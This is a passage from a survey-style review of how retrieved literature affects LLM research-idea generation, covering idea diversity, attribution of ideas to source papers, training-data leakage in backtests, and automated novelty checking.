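Even when given the right papers, the large commercial models of late 2025 mostly identified the topic but missed the idea. The trained model did far better, and its advantage carried over to fields outside its training data, which came only from natural language processing. In 30 head-to-head pairs, two doctoral students found its predictions closer to the real insights about 90% of the time, excluding ties. Part of the gain may come from the model learning what a similarity judge scores highly. He-Yueya and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, but both were Gemini models, and the advantage shrank somewhat when Qwen3-14B was the judge.

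GIANTS has no version without papers, so it measures how well models combine literature, not how much the literature adds. The closest test is a side comparison in which another small model, SciThinker-4B, did better with both parent papers than with one.

In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of literature more systematically. They gave GPT-5 the titles and abstracts of the references that most influenced a real later paper, and GPT-5 predicted that paper's title and abstract. Scores again ran from 1 to 10, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

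| Input to GPT-5 | Similarity to the real paper |
|---|---|
| Influential references | 5.64 |
| Plus related papers from a similarity search | 5.59 |
| Plus earlier papers by the same authors | 5.72 |
| Search tools and the full earlier record | 5.86 |

The similarity search did not improve the score. An agent that could search all the earlier literature did slightly better, at about three times the cost. For comparison, submitting a randomly chosen influential reference unchanged scored 4.31. So most of the score comes from being in the right research area, and extra papers from that area are largely redundant.

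### Better-documented answers that are no more correct

The clearest case in which retrieval barely helped is *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 research decisions in four areas of AI research. In each task, the system chooses which direction will gain momentum, names the main bottleneck in an area, ranks research plans or picks a suitable venue for a project. Each task has a cutoff date in late 2025 and a store of earlier papers, and the answers come from later papers.

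Tian and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, without retrieval, with plain retrieval, and inside three research agents. Agreement with later research, scored from 0 to 1 and averaged over the four models, was 0.617 without retrieval and 0.622 with plain retrieval. The agents, which included versions of Chain of Ideas and ResearchAgent, reached 0.635 to 0.642.

Retrieving papers did make the answers more persuasive, as measured by a score trained on human ratings, which rose from 0.596 without retrieval to 0.628 with plain retrieval and about 0.65 with the agents. But one planning answer scored 0.89 for how well the evidence supported it and 0.20 for agreement with what happened. It ranked an evaluation problem last because the tools were immature, while the reference answer treated the same problem as the top priority. Tian and colleagues call this evidence-decision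 decoupling, where a system cites relevant evidence and draws the wrong conclusion from it. When the researchers made the agents check how the evidence bore on the decision before answering, agreement with later research rose by 0.028.

The results of ForeSci and THEORIZER conflict less than they appear to. ForeSci's options are mostly mainstream directions in well-known areas, so its task resembles THEORIZER's accuracy goal, where papers also made almost no difference. Papers produced a large gain only when the model had to go beyond familiar ideas. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but it fits the finding from question answering that retrieval helps most with rare facts.

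The most direct evidence that literature can nudge a model toward different ideas is still the ablation by Baek and colleagues, in which random references scored better than none. THEORIZER provides weaker evidence. When Jansen and colleagues repeated the same query, theories the model wrote from memory soon began to duplicate one another, and this happened less when it had papers. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) studies such effects on diversity across several model generations and includes a condition with no literature.

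### When the model has already read the future

A backtest that compares a model's performance with and without retrieved papers is fair only if the model has not seen the later papers in training. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly unaided and 30% with papers, a gain of 10 points. If it also remembered the answers to half of the questions, it would score 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% unaided and 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 65% with papers. The gain would halve to 5 points, although the papers would be just as useful on the questions it did not remember. The bias could also go the other way, if a retrieved paper helps the model recall a result it would otherwise have missed.

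*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of research agents on biomedical studies, cites work showing that models told to ignore what they learned after a certain date still use that knowledge when it bears on the question. The benchmark therefore uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest cutoff among the models it evaluates. Checking each paper's earliest appearance removed 95 candidates that had been public as preprints.

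How much this kind of memory matters seems to depend on the task. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting news events, finds that questions from before a model's cutoff can substantially overstate its ability to forecast unaided. Predicting research ideas seems less vulnerable:

- Ajith and colleagues found little effect. GPT-5.2, whose training data overlap the test period, scored 5.60, and GPT-5, whose data do not, scored 5.64.
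- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares ideas from models with papers that people published in 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a March 2026 cutoff, did not match papers from before that date any better than papers from after it.
- In *Reconstruction* (2026), systems try to recover a paper's idea from its bibliography. On papers published after the models' cutoffs, a system of several agents still matched 31% on average, against 12% for the best single model.

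A plausible reason is that a news question has a short answer that is easy to remember, while a model has to rebuild an idea from a vague memory of one paper among millions. This makes it somewhat less of a concern that models may have seen the GIANTS test papers, which date from July 2023 onwards. That date separates them from the papers used to train GIANTS-4B, but the underlying model and the Gemini models are newer and have probably seen many of the test papers. The models' low scores suggest that having seen them did not help much.

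None of this proves that a test is free of leaks, because developers state the cutoff dates and outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Tian and colleagues therefore searched all 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that first appeared after the cutoff. They found 117 candidates and checked them manually, and none was a leak. This check would catch a model that names a later method, but not one that has read about the method and is influenced by it without naming it.

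THEORIZER provides stronger evidence because GPT-4.1's cutoff is a full year before the first test paper. A gap that long requires an older model, however. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so repeating the experiment with it, using 12 months of papers to read and six to test on, would mean waiting until the end of 2027. Supplying fewer months of papers would shorten the wait, but the model would then have less to gain from newer facts.

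## How the chosen papers steer and narrow the ideas

A laboratory usually wants to pick a few ideas from dozens, so the ideas need to be varied as well as good. THEORIZER's output was less repetitive when it had retrieved papers, but fifty ideas based on the same eight papers could easily all be versions of one idea.

### Same papers, similar ideas

Researchers at the University of Technology Nuremberg measured both effects in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only how they chose the papers. They compared five selections: the papers closest to the topic, the most cited papers, those found by SciPIP's combined search, ResearchAgent's core paper with its references, and the citation chains of Chain of Ideas. In a sixth condition, the model received only the topic.

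For each of 15 machine learning topics, each selection rule picked ten sets of eight papers, supplied as titles and abstracts. Ten open-weight models each wrote five ideas from every set, or 50 per rule on each topic, plus 50 per topic without papers. This produced 45,000 ideas in total. The main comparison uses the four models released in 2025, which are unlikely to have seen any of the papers in training because every paper dates from 2026.

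The researchers computed an embedding for each idea and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between pairs:

diversity = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of ideas

Fifty ideas form 1,225 pairs, and in 100 of them both ideas come from the same set of eight papers. Diversity within a set is the average over those 100 pairs, and pooled diversity is the average over all 1,225.

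Under all five rules, ideas generated from a single set of papers were less diverse than ideas generated without literature, by 5.6% to 17.9%. When the ideas from all ten of a rule's sets were pooled, four of the rules produced ideas that were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than those generated without literature, while Chain of Ideas produced ideas that were 0.8% less diverse. The Chain of Ideas sets were also the most alike, with an average distance of 0.046 between their centres, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other rules. After controlling for topic and rule, greater distance between sets was still associated with more diverse ideas (r = 0.50). So papers draw ideas closer to their own content, and getting a wider range of ideas requires sets of papers that differ more from each other.

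Papers hardly changed the average quality of the ideas, which GPT-5.6 Sol scored at 5.83 out of 10 without papers and between 5.72 and 5.91 with them. Scores for significance rose slightly, from 7.05 without papers to 7.13–7.29 with them, and scores for feasibility fell from 6.06 to 5.47–5.84. Novelty, judged against papers that a language model found on the web, also varied little between the rules. In a check on 20 ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol's quality scores correlated at only 0.31 with the average ratings of three doctoral students, so small differences in quality scores mean little.

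The effects also varied widely between topics, which the averages don't show. All five rules raised diversity and lowered quality in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, but they lowered diversity and raised quality in applications to neuroscience, cognitive science and physics.

### Tracing an idea to its papers

To find out which of the eight papers had shaped an idea, the Nuremberg researchers adapted a method that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed for question answering in *Attributing Response to Context*. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method uses those probabilities:

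1. The model writes an idea with all eight papers in its prompt.
2. The software removes one paper and runs the model over the same finished text, recording the probabilities it now assigns at each step. The model does not write a new idea.
3. The software measures how far the probabilities moved at each token. It averages the result separately over the idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan.
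4. It repeats this for the other seven papers and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100% for each part. The paper with the largest share is the leading paper for that part.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities with all the papers, Q is the set with one removed, and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

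The sums run over all possible next tokens. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Because the result cannot exceed 1, a single surprising word cannot dominate the average.

Suppose a model has written "fish oil may relieve Raynaud's by thinning the" and can continue only with "blood" or "skin". With all the papers, it gives "blood" a probability of 80%. Without the paper on blood viscosity, this falls to 40%, and the average of the two is 60%. The divergence is

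½ (0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4)) + ½ (0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4)) ≈ 0.125

Removing a paper on platelets lowers the probability only to 70%, and the divergence is about 0.010. If removing any of the other six papers changes nothing, the viscosity paper accounts for 93% of the influence and the platelet paper for 7%.

If two papers report the same fact, removing one paper at a time gives both low scores, because the other still supplies the fact and little changes. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, instead estimate each document's effect across different combinations of the others. This shares credit more fairly but takes far more computation, since eight papers have 256 combinations.

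The Nuremberg researchers compared their scores with people's judgements of which papers an idea drew on. The scores correlated with those judgements at 0.45, while the people's judgements correlated with each other at only 0.36. They also asked the model to list its sources after it had written an idea. The list included the leading paper for 78% of idea parts, compared with 53% when they substituted the model's list for another idea from the same papers. Neither check is conclusive, since a model's account of its own sources can be wrong, but the scores clearly carry some information about the particular idea.

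### One or two papers lead most ideas

In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers between them led all four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper led every part. If the leader of each part were picked at random, one or two papers would lead all four in only about 10% of ideas. Two ideas from the same set also had the same leading paper for a given part in about 40% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

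Sets of ideas that relied on more varied papers were more diverse (r = 0.70), but this correlation does not show that forcing a model to rely on other papers would broaden its ideas.

In one example from the study, Gemma 4, a Google model, worked from eight papers. They included LangFlow, a way of generating text by gradually removing noise, and TraceRouter, a way of blocking the paths inside a model that carry harmful content. Gemma 4 proposed blocking such paths in a model like LangFlow. TraceRouter contributed most to the core idea, with a 67.6% share, and LangFlow contributed most to the motivation, with 52.4%. The other six papers contributed little. TraceRouter also contributed most to the core idea in three of the other four proposals that Gemma 4 wrote from this set.

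LangFlow and TraceRouter were the first two papers in the prompt, which may help explain their influence. When the researchers shuffled the eight papers, the first one shown still had 21.7% to 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model, compared with 12.5% if all eight had equal influence. The next most influential position had 12.5% to 16.4%. Longer abstracts also had more influence, about 4.6 percentage points for each doubling in length. A paper's relevance to the topic had no clear effect of its own.

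Part of the first paper's advantage may come from the method, because removing that paper also moves another into first place. But if the advantage is real, even routine sorting choices affect which paper gets extra weight. The most-cited rule lists the most cited paper first, while Chain of Ideas, as implemented here, lists the oldest first.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles resembled the first article most. For question answering, *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that randomly ordered passages gave answers as accurate as deliberately ordered ones. Order may matter less in question answering because a model can often find the right answer wherever it appears, whereas many ideas could follow from the same papers and a small influence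 can decide between them.

The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of how Gemma 4 handles conflicting documents, the bias towards one position varied at least fivefold with header wording and how much text the documents shared. An engineer therefore cannot measure the advantage of the first position in one prompt and apply the same correction to every prompt.

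### Newer models gain less variety from papers

The Nuremberg researchers also gave the same papers to the 2026 successors of the four 2025 models. Papers raised pooled diversity by an average of 0.015 across the five rules in the 2025 models but lowered it by 0.015 in the 2026 models. Ideas written with papers were about equally diverse in both generations, but the newer models produced more diverse ideas without papers than the older ones did.

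The trend for quality was the opposite. Papers lowered the average score by 0.17 in the 2025 models and raised it by 0.08 in the 2026 models. But quality fell from the 2025 to the 2026 models both with papers (by 0.09) and without them (by 0.34), so the papers mainly limited a decline.

Both shifts were statistically significant but varied a lot between model families. Diversity gains from papers fell most for Qwen and GLM, two Chinese families, and did not fall for Nvidia's Nemotron. Three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not clearly fit the trend either. For GPT-5.6 Luna, pooled diversity was 0.273 without papers and as high as 0.342 with them, but quality was highest without them. A laboratory that changes its model should probably rerun the comparison.

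When the 2026 models reasoned before answering, their quality scores rose by 0.33, but ideas generated from the same papers were still 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse than ideas generated without literature.

### How the ideas compare with human research

The Nuremberg study has no human ideas for comparison. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 machine ideas with published papers in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. Each run started with five related papers, called seed papers, from 2020 to 2025. The researchers used five language models and five ways of generating ideas:

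- a single-pass baseline, in which the model reads the seed papers and writes one idea
- AI Scientist, which criticises and revises its idea and can search for papers
- ResearchAgent, which develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn
- Agent Laboratory, in which a simulated postdoc and doctoral student discuss a plan
- Co-Scientist, which ranks competing hypotheses in a tournament

All the prompts asked for something novel. The researchers then measured the ideas in four ways.

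Breadth is the average distance between ideas in the same research area, computed like the diversity score in the Nuremberg study. It was 0.554 for machine ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers from the same area. The machine ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 scientific fields, all except mathematics.

The second measure is the distance from an idea to the average embedding of its five seed papers. The average distance was 0.322 for machine ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds.

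Tang and Yang measured frontier coverage, the share of a field's popular keywords that the ideas mention. They counted the most frequent 10% of keywords in the following year's papers as popular. Machine-generated ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, and human follow-on papers covered 36.5%.

The fourth measure, potential impact, is the average citation score of the 20 published papers closest to an idea in its research area, with each paper scored relative to others from the same area and year. Machine ideas averaged 0.387, and human follow-on papers averaged 0.492. The measure is a rough estimate of impact, since it correlated at only about 0.16 with papers' own citation scores when Tang and Yang tried it on human papers.

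The machine ideas also changed methods much more often than questions. Only 10.5% contained a research question missing from the seed papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found something similar when agents tried to improve AI systems. Only three of the 252 best solutions still counted as novel approaches after manual review.

### What further searching changed

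The table compares the five ways of generating ideas. The last column shows frontier coverage, with the score of the matching human papers in brackets.

| System | Breadth | Distance from seed papers | Frontier coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass baseline | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% (37.7%) |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% (36.0%) |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% (33.6%) |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% (37.5%) |
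| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% (37.7%) |

The baseline, which could not search, stayed closest to its seed papers, but none of the other four covered more frontier keywords. Tang and Yang conclude that searching helps an agent move beyond its starting papers without changing the overall pattern.

The first half of that conclusion is shaky because the systems differ in much more than search. Tang and Yang write that all four agents could search, but they describe searches only for AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. Agent Laboratory moved furthest from the seed papers, yet it appears to have worked only from those papers and its own dialogue. Its prompt required each output to be very different from the last and to specify which machine learning models to use, even in fields such as ecology or medicine. Either instruction could move an idea away from the seed papers without any new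 literature. To isolate the effect of search, they would need to run one of these systems with its search tool on and off.

### How much of the gap is real

The comparison with human work also favors the humans. A later paper counts as follow-on work if it cites just one of the five seeds, perhaps only for a dataset or a piece of software. The systems received five related papers and instructions to build on them, so we would expect their ideas to stay closer to the seeds.

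The human follow-on papers also drew on results and discussions that appeared after the seed papers, while the agents could retrieve only what existed when the seeds came out. That helps the human papers match next year's keywords. The language models may have learned about later research in training, which would bias the comparison in the other direction, so Tang and Yang consider their gap conservative. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

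These objections apply less to the breadth result, because it compares machine ideas with human papers from the same period. But it still depends on embeddings, which can differ because of wording rather than method. Tang and Yang reduced this problem by having a language model rewrite papers and ideas in the same format. They also found the same pattern using a different formula for breadth, but with the same embeddings.

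*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) gives stronger support and does not rely on distances. For each of 11,683 published papers, the study identified four to eight earlier papers that probably led to it. Nine models were given the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea, and another model then sorted the human and machine ideas into types. Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the machine ideas. In two models examined more closely, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of ideas, compared with 2% of human ideas. Human ideas were much more likely to replace one specific component (9% against 1%).

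The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which is close to telling them to connect the papers. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and found the same preference for making connections. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts moved their mix of ideas slightly further from the human mix, and so did extended reasoning. This raises doubts about systems designed to combine a problem with an inspiration, since models already combine things far more often than people do. Models may instead lack distant material to combine, or the habit of questioning one part of an existing method.

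*IdeaTaste* used more than 90,000 proposals to test whether machine ideas that differ from human ones are just as good. In a blinded review, experts found that the proposals that did not match later human papers were weaker. Richer context and more agents helped little.

The evidence that literature itself causes the narrowing still has one gap, because Tang and Yang always supplied seed papers and so did not test how narrow the same models' ideas would have been without any. The Nuremberg study makes that comparison, but only for machine learning and only between machine-generated ideas.

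### Varying and reordering the papers

The best-supported advice is to change the papers between ideas. A laboratory that wants 50 ideas should get more variety from ten sets of papers with five ideas each than from one set with 50. The sets should also differ widely from each other, which won't happen if the selection rule keeps returning the same few chains. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. People produce varied ideas partly because each person knows different things, while a language model starts every session with the same knowledge. Different papers may partly substitute for different people's backgrounds.

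A laboratory should also generate some ideas without papers, as Si and colleagues did with half of theirs. This makes more sense as newer models produce more varied ideas unaided. Testing it takes almost no extra work, because the software only has to leave the papers out.

Reordering the papers also takes little effort, but it is less certain to help. The first paper would still have an advantage, but a system could spread that advantage by generating eight ideas from eight papers and putting a different paper first for each. Nobody has yet shown that this makes the ideas more diverse. Trimming abstracts to similar lengths would address the bias from abstract length, but it may remove an important caveat.

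With an open-weight model, a system could use attribution scores to drop the leading paper before the next round. The Nuremberg researchers suggest using attribution to choose sources but have not tested it. They did try asking the model to name its sources while it wrote. The number of leading papers per idea rose from 1.75 to 2.01, yet the ideas from each set became about 10% more alike. Neither change was statistically significant.

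## Checking whether a hypothesis is new

Once a system has an idea, it can use retrieval a second time to check whether somebody has already published it. The system searches for the closest earlier work, compares it with the idea, and then rejects, revises or accepts the idea. SCIMON uses a simple version of this check, rewriting an idea until nothing in its corpus resembles it too closely. Many of the novelty scores in the comparisons so far came from such checks, so faults in the checks also affect the scores.

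Checking whether a hypothesis is new is harder than searching for source material, because the system has to find the particular paper that contains the idea, even if the paper describes it in different words. A system looking for inspiration can miss a good paper and still find another that helps.

### Scideator's checker

*Scideator* (Radensky, Siangliulue and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps researchers combine parts of papers into ideas and then checks those ideas. The tool splits every paper and idea into facets, phrases of up to seven words that describe the purpose (the problem), the mechanism (the proposed solution) and the evaluation (how to tell whether the solution works). For Swanson's hypothesis, these might be "delay Raynaud's attacks", "fish oil to thin the blood" and "timed cold-water test".

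The check has four steps:

1. Collect candidates. The software starts with the papers it used to generate ideas, plus related ones. A language model writes keywords and possible titles for the idea and searches for those. Another search compares the whole idea with passages inside papers.
2. Narrow them down. Embeddings select the 100 candidates closest to the idea, and a language model reorders these by shared facets. Papers that match the idea's field of application and all three facets come first. Next are papers with the same field and purpose, then papers that match on purpose, mechanism or evaluation, and finally partial matches. The top ten go forward.
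3. Compare. A language model labels the idea "novel" or "not novel" and names the papers behind its verdict. Its prompt includes 20 examples of each label, with reasons.
4. Suggest changes. If the idea is not novel, the model offers three alternatives, each replacing one facet.

A trial of fish oil in Raynaud's patients would therefore rank first, followed by a trial of another drug for Raynaud's, and then a paper on fish oil and heart disease. If the search finds only the last two, the checker should label the hypothesis novel.

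The definition of novelty is easy to satisfy. An idea counts as novel if it differs from the retrieved papers in at least one core facet, combines facets in a new way, or applies them in a new field. Under a literal reading, a new way of measuring the outcome would be enough.

### What the search contributes

Radensky and colleagues tested the search on 58 ideas that earlier papers had covered. They kept the comparison step the same and changed only how the software chose its ten papers.

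| How the checker chose its papers | Old ideas caught |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 52 of 58 (89.7%) |
| General relevance instead of shared facets | 8 of 58 (13.8%) |
| Embeddings, no reordering by a language model | 6 of 58 (10.3%) |
| Passage search alone | 5 of 58 (8.6%) |
| Keyword search alone | 3 of 58 (5.2%) |

Ranking papers by facets accounted for most of the improvement. When the checker ranked them by general relevance instead, it caught 8 old ideas rather than 52, although the two methods had about eight of their ten papers in common. Presumably the paper that showed an idea was old was often among those that only the facet ranking selected.

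Because this test contained only old ideas, a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. A separate test of the comparison step included 26 novel ideas and 17 old ones, and every prompt received the same ten papers for each idea. Scideator's prompt was correct on 81% of the ideas, a plain instruction on 68%, and the prompt from The AI Scientist on 47%, which is worse than the 60% a checker would get by always answering "novel". Two of the researchers set the correct labels by judging each idea only against its ten papers, so "novel" in this test means only that the idea was not in those papers.

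### What an empty search means

A single paper can show that an idea is old, and anyone who doubts this can read the paper. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the idea is new, because it may have missed a relevant paper.

Seventeen of the 22 researchers who tried Scideator used its novelty checker as planned, and they changed their novelty ratings most when it labelled an idea "not novel". One found the list of related work "very convincing" in those cases and less so when the label was "novel". Another relied on the references and paid little attention to the model's reasons, because they "can be kind of made up". Participants also complained that the checker labelled ideas "novel" too often and missed important papers. Radensky and colleagues think the limit of ten papers, which they set to keep the tool fast, may be partly responsible.

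A worked example shows how much missed papers can distort a novelty rate. Suppose a system writes 1,000 ideas, of which 300 are new and 700 repeat published work, and suppose the checker never rejects a new idea. If it catches 90% of the old ones, about the rate of the complete Scideator system, it rejects 630 and lets 70 through. It reports 370 novel ideas, or 37%, when the true figure is 30%. If it catches only 5%, as keyword search alone did, it rejects 35 and reports 965 novel ideas, or 96.5%. More than two-thirds of those are old. In general,

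apparent novelty rate = 1 − c × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of new ideas and c is the share of old ideas that the checker catches.

A weak checker also hides real differences between systems. If 30% of one system's ideas are new and 50% of another's are, a checker that catches only 5% of the ideas that aren't new will label 96.5% and 97.5% of them as new, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to one.

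An imperfect checker can also create false differences between systems. Suppose two systems both produce 30% new ideas, but the checker catches 90% of the old ideas from the first and only 60% from the second, which paraphrases its sources better. The reported rates of new ideas are then 37% and 58%, so the second system wrongly appears more original.

Revision loops add to the problem because they give a rejected idea another try. If a system only rewords an old idea after each rejection, and the checker has a 90% chance of catching it each time, the idea has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, so the true figure is probably lower, but extra attempts can't make an old idea less likely to pass.

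### Copied ideas and The AI Scientist

Gupta and Pruthi examined copying directly in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025). Their annotators looked for plagiarism by tracing AI-written research documents back to earlier work, according to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers who only have to score an idea's novelty may rely on an impression instead of searching for a source. This may explain how machine-generated ideas can do well in blind reviews, like the one by Si and colleagues, and still turn out to have close predecessors.

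Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, cite the plagiarism study and a 2025 evaluation of The AI Scientist by Beel, Kan and Baumgart as evidence that automatic checks can label well-established ideas as novel. In their view, the checks don't tie their reasoning to earlier papers and can be misled by small changes in wording.

The AI Scientist searches by keyword and compares the results with its idea over several rounds, without separating purpose from mechanism. Scideator's experiments suggest that both the search and the comparison are weak. Keyword search alone caught 3 of 58 old ideas, and The AI Scientist's prompt did worse than always answering "novel". Neither experiment ran The AI Scientist's whole check.

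Sternlicht and colleagues did run it, using the version from The AI Scientist-v2, in which an agent searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds before giving a verdict. They also tested the checker from Scideator, a system four of them had helped develop.

The test set included papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Of these, 154 were accepted papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, and 145 were rejected papers whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote 154 ideas from only the name of a research area, and these were all assumed not to be novel. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs of human and machine ideas, most of which the strongest judge had got wrong, and found the human idea more novel every time.

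A plain prompt to a language model scored 8 to 29 points out of 100 higher than both specialised checkers on macro-F1 (here the average of the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel") and cost up to 32 times less. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of novelty. The test counted an idea as novel only if it would meet the standard of a top conference, while Scideator's checker accepts any new combination. But the result is consistent with the complaint that Scideator's checker labels ideas "novel" too often.

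### Does searching improve the verdict?

Sternlicht and colleagues also gave ordinary judges five abstracts of related work for each idea. On the human-written ideas, this raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 70.7 to 76.4 and that of GPT-5.4 from 66.6 to 72.6. It did not help the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.5 without the abstracts and 80.2 with them. When half the ideas were machine-written, only one of the six judges improved significantly.

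The search may have been too weak, so they built a stronger one in which GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web with no time limit before answering. It scored 78, which was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which adding the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rightly called an idea that joined two concepts novel. After it received papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. A judge could wrongly reject Swanson's hypothesis in the same way, since other scientists had already published both halves of it.

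The opposite error also occurred. Without papers, a judge correctly described an idea as a mixture of known components. Given five abstracts that did not contain the idea, it called the idea novel relative to the work provided. The judge had relied on the abstracts over what it learned in training, as if they were the whole literature.

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the papers. Sternlicht and colleagues showed judges pairs of ideas, one written by a human and one by a machine, and asked which was novel. In one version, they added that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Adding this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Even if some of the labels are wrong, GPT-5.4 must have been wrong at least once on each of those pairs.

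They also compared ideas from stronger and weaker models of the same family, a common use of such judges. Changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points, much more than many published leads in novelty.

### A score instead of a yes or no

Yu and colleagues built a graded check for their comparison of the Creative AI Researcher with other systems. It works like this:

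1. GPT-5.4 rewrites each idea as an abstract of about 250 words, so that ideas from all systems have the same form.
2. The software searches Semantic Scholar for papers published before a fixed date.
3. A language model ranks the results by relevance, and the ten most relevant papers go forward.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each read the abstract and the ten papers. They rate from 0 to 10 how much of the proposed method those papers have already applied to the idea's research task.
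5. The methodological novelty score is 10 minus the average rating.

If the three ratings are 2, 3 and 4, the average overlap is 3 and the idea scores 7. The question concerns the idea's own research task, so a familiar method applied to a new problem, such as fish oil for Raynaud's in 1986, can still score well.

Yu and colleagues compared the scores with expert ratings of 98 proposals from the study by Si and colleagues, half written by people and half by machines. The rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Yu and colleagues had already used these proposals to choose the settings for search and ranking, so the correlation might be lower on new proposals.

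The judge's correlation of 0.39 may be about as high as can be measured, because the experts did not agree much with each other either. When Yu and colleagues randomly split each proposal's reviewers into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.26. A standard adjustment for the small number of reviewers raises this to 0.42, with a wide interval from 0.11 to 0.61.

The same three models also rated originality without any search, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.36 to 0.38. The search can therefore have added very little, which matches what Sternlicht and colleagues found. It did give a person ten papers to check for the idea.

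### Judging with the right papers supplied

RINoBench, a benchmark by Schopf and Färber, removes the search step. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, each with about 25 related papers that the submission cited. The model reads these and scores the idea from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The correct answer is the average of the human reviewers' novelty scores. Schopf and Färber dropped every paper on which the reviewers' scores differed by more than one point.

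GPT-5 did best of the seven models tested, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, but choosing scores at random would give about 18.5 on this test set. No model correctly identified any idea in the "not novel" class. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would give an average error of 0.86.

The models' explanations looked much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers made about overlap with earlier work, and the papers supported almost all of its claims. However, another language model did this marking, and GPT-5 wrote more arguments than the reviewers did, which makes high coverage easier. Still, the models seem able to find the relevant overlaps but unable to turn them into a sensible score, and they mostly answered 3 or 4.

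Later models did no better. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, and the best macro-F1 was 17.1, from Claude Opus 4.5. The paper then tried another method, in which an open-weight model first reasons about the idea in writing without giving a score. A small classifier, trained on RINoBench's 1,104 training examples, predicts a novelty class from the model's internal state at the end of that reasoning. The software adds this class to the text, and the model writes an explanation to fit it.

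This beat the best alternative for each model by 22% on average and reached 25.2 with Gemma 3 27B, which is still a low score. The classifier had an advantage over a plain prompt because it was trained on data that showed how reviewers distribute their scores. But fine-tuned models had also learned from reviewers' scores, and they did worse. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains better information about novelty than the model's score reflects. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

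All of these models are older than the current ones, and GPT-6 Astra's results in the InsightPro study suggest that current models may judge better. Reviewers' scores are also an imperfect standard, because reviewers rated novelty and significance together on the ICLR forms.

### Reports instead of verdicts

If models are better at finding overlaps than at scoring them, a checker might be more useful if it listed the overlaps it found and left the verdict to a person. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva et al., 2025) takes roughly this approach, with a system that writes a two-part review of an idea.

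The part on contribution identifies how the idea might be new, such as in its concept, data or method of evaluation. The software searches for papers on each of these points, follows the references of the most relevant ones, and compares every paper's abstract with the idea on each point. It can therefore show that an idea is new in its data but old in its method, which a single label could not express.

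The part on soundness looks for studies that used similar methods and reports where those methods worked and where they failed. The system reads the methods and results sections of papers as well as the abstracts. A check for novelty alone would not report known failures, which are useful to a laboratory even when the idea is new.

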